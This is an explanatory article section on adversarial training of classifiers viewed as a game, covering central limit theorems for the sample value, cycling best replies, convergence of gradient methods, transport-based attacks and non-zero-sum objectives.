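In September 2026, Kim and Kwon proved two central limit theorems that describe how the sample value fluctuates. The theorems assume that the adversary incurs a smooth penalty for each move, such as (distance/epsilon)^r with r > 1. More generally, the penalty must be a strictly convex function of the displacement that grows faster than linearly and meets a further geometric condition. The theorems exclude the hard budget because, under a hard budget, a slight change in the data can make the value jump.

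Let g(x, i) be the classifier's guarantee on a class-i input x, meaning the smallest sum of the probability of a correct answer and the cost of the move. If the optimal g is unique, then

√n ( V_n − E[V_n] ) → N(0, σ²), where σ² is the variance of g over a random labelled input.

For two classes, Kim and Kwon prove that the optimal g is unique when both classes have densities on connected regions and the optimal attack leaves some mass unmatched. If the attack matches all the mass, we can add a constant to g for one class and subtract it for the other. The new g is also optimal but generally has a different variance, so the formula no longer determines σ².

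Since g lies between 0 and 1, σ is at most 1/2. With 3,000 inputs, a 95 per cent interval therefore extends at most 0.018 on either side of V_n. But the interval is for the expected sample value, which may lie below V, so only its lower end is a valid limit for V.

The second theorem shows that adding random noise to every input removes this bias. If the noise has a sufficiently smooth density and the data have light enough tails, the value of the noisy sample is approximately normally distributed around the value of the noisy population. This gives a two-sided interval for the value of the noisy game if its optimal g is unique.

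The upper end of the interval for the noisy game is also an upper bound on V, the value of the original game. The noisy population is an average of shifted copies of the original population. Each copy has value V, and the value is concave in the population, so the value of the noisy game is at least V. The bound is useful only if the noise is small enough to leave the value almost unchanged.

The results even say something about a hard budget. Let C(b) be the value with a hard budget b, and let P be the value with the cost (distance/epsilon)^r. An error is worth 1 to the adversary, so moving farther than epsilon never pays, and P ≤ C(epsilon). For any s below 1, moves of at most s · epsilon cost at most s^r, so

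C(s · epsilon) − s^r ≤ P ≤ C(epsilon).

With r = 20 and s = 0.8, the additive term is 0.012. A lower bound on P is then also a lower bound on C(epsilon), and adding 0.012 to an upper bound on P gives an upper bound on C(0.8 · epsilon).

Learning a good classifier is harder than estimating these fluctuations. Kim and Kwon bound the expected excess risk of a classifier that is optimal on the sample by a constant times n^(−1/d) in d ≥ 3 dimensions. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so training on a thousand times as many images would lower this bound by less than 1 per cent. The rate improves if the data lie close to a set of much lower dimension.

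### Why alternating best replies can cycle

Suppose the players take turns, each playing a best response to the other's last move. In the earlier example with a strong and a weak feature, the class means are (1, 0.3) and (−1, −0.3), the budget is 0.5 per feature, and the optimal risk is 0.309. If the classifier starts with the weights that are best without an adversary, the game proceeds as follows.

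| Round | Classifier's weights | Class-1 mean after the attack | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.3) | (0.5, −0.2) | 0.337 |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.2) | (0.5, 0.8) | 0.434 |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.8) | (0.5, −0.2) | 0.462 |
| 4 | (0.5, −0.2) | (0.5, 0.8) | 0.434 |

The adversary can move the weak feature far enough to reverse its meaning. The classifier then reverses the weight, the adversary reverses the attack, and this repeats forever. Every classifier after the first round is worse than the one at the start. Maria-Florina Balcan and colleagues proved in 2023 that alternating best replies may fail to converge in this kind of game, which has linear classifiers and both robust and non-robust features, even though it has a unique pure equilibrium.

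Smaller steps can prevent the cycle. If the classifier changes its weights only slightly in response to each attack, a positive weight on the weak feature shrinks, because the attacked feature points the wrong way, and a negative weight rises for the same reason. The weight therefore settles near 0. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, state a general result of this kind for training losses that are convex in the model's parameters. After H gradient steps of a suitable size, the average of the parameters has an adversarial loss within

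G · B / √H + (average error of the adversary)

of the optimum, where G bounds the size of the gradient and B is the initial distance from the optimal parameters. If G and B are both 1, the first term falls to 0.01 after 10,000 steps. The second term measures how far each attack falls short of the best reply, and more training does not remove it. Networks are not convex in their parameters, so the theorem does not cover them.

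Updating the attack and the model together, with small steps for both, does not guarantee convergence either. Suppose the classifier controls a number w, the adversary controls a number m, and the classifier's gain is the product wm. The equilibrium is at w = m = 0. If both players take gradient steps of size 0.1 simultaneously, their distance from the equilibrium grows by 0.5 per cent per step and they spiral outwards. The extragradient method takes a trial step, then updates the original point using the gradients found at the trial point. With the same step size, the distance shrinks by 0.5 per cent per step.

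### Better attacks from transport geometry

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues try to reduce the adversary's error. Their game penalizes each of the adversary's moves by λ times its squared distance. The usual attack follows the gradient separately from each input and may stop at a poor local maximum. A large enough λ makes the maximization for each input concave, so gradient ascent solves it, but the adversary then barely moves the data.

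An attack can be tested for optimality by comparing where it sends different inputs. Suppose it sends one input to a and another to b, and swapping the destinations would reduce the total squared distance. The swap leaves the losses at a and b unchanged and lowers the penalty for distance, so the original attack was not optimal. An optimal attack must therefore be cyclically monotone, which means that no rearrangement of its destinations reduces the total squared distance. If a rearrangement would reduce the average squared distance by M, the attack falls short of the best reply by at least λM.

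In one dimension, gradient ascent with small enough steps always passes this test, but in two dimensions it can fail. In one of the paper's examples, λ is 3 and the loss has two peaks. Gradient ascent moves the input (−1, 1) to (2.17, 1.98) and the input (1, −1) to about (−3.97, −1.99), which reverses their left-to-right order. Exchanging the two destinations reduces the total squared distance from 36.7 to 28.0, and this alone gains the adversary an average of 13 per input. In classification, such an exchange makes sense only between inputs with the same label, because the loss depends on the label.

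The first of the paper's two methods, multi-start particle ascent, alternates between taking gradient steps and finding the best reassignment of destinations within a batch. The second uses a specially built neural network to represent the attack as the gradient of a convex function, and such gradients are always cyclically monotone. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and on control tasks with uncertain physical parameters, the second method gave the strongest robustness overall, and the first was competitive with existing methods for the same kind of adversary.

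Cyclical monotonicity is necessary for an optimal attack but far from sufficient, since leaving every input unchanged also satisfies it. The methods still depend on gradient steps to find destinations with a high loss. When moves within a hard budget carry no penalty, shortening them does not help the adversary.

### Different objectives for the two players

Alexander Robey and colleagues argued in 2023 that adversarial training should not be a zero-sum game. In the standard version, the classifier minimises a surrogate loss and the adversary maximises the same loss, although the adversary is meant to cause errors. With three or more classes, maximising the surrogate loss can conflict with causing errors.

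Suppose the correct label is 1, and the adversary can move an input to either of two points. At the first, the network gives labels 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. At the second, it gives them 0.45, 0.55 and 0. The cross-entropy loss, minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct label, is 0.92 at the first point and 0.80 at the second. An adversary who maximises this loss chooses the first point, even though the network classifies it correctly and misclassifies the second.

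Robey and colleagues therefore give the players different objectives. The adversary looks for the point where some wrong label beats the correct one by the largest margin, so it finds an error whenever an allowed perturbation causes one. The classifier then minimises the surrogate loss at that point. In their experiments, the new attack matched and sometimes outperformed the strongest existing attacks. Training against it made classifiers about as robust as standard adversarial training did, and it avoided robust overfitting, in which error on new data under attack rises late in training.

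With two classes, the conflict does not arise, because a decreasing surrogate loss is largest where the score for the correct label is lowest. With more classes, the standard objective still gives an upper bound on the number of errors if the adversary maximises it exactly. Whenever the network errs, the correct label has a probability of at most 1/2, so the cross-entropy is at least ln 2. The largest cross-entropy the adversary can reach, divided by ln 2, is therefore at least the error count. In practice the adversary finds only an approximate maximum, and the loss there may be too low to reveal an error that a better-directed attack would find. If the players have separate objectives, the minimax theorems no longer apply, because they require one player's loss to be the other's gain.
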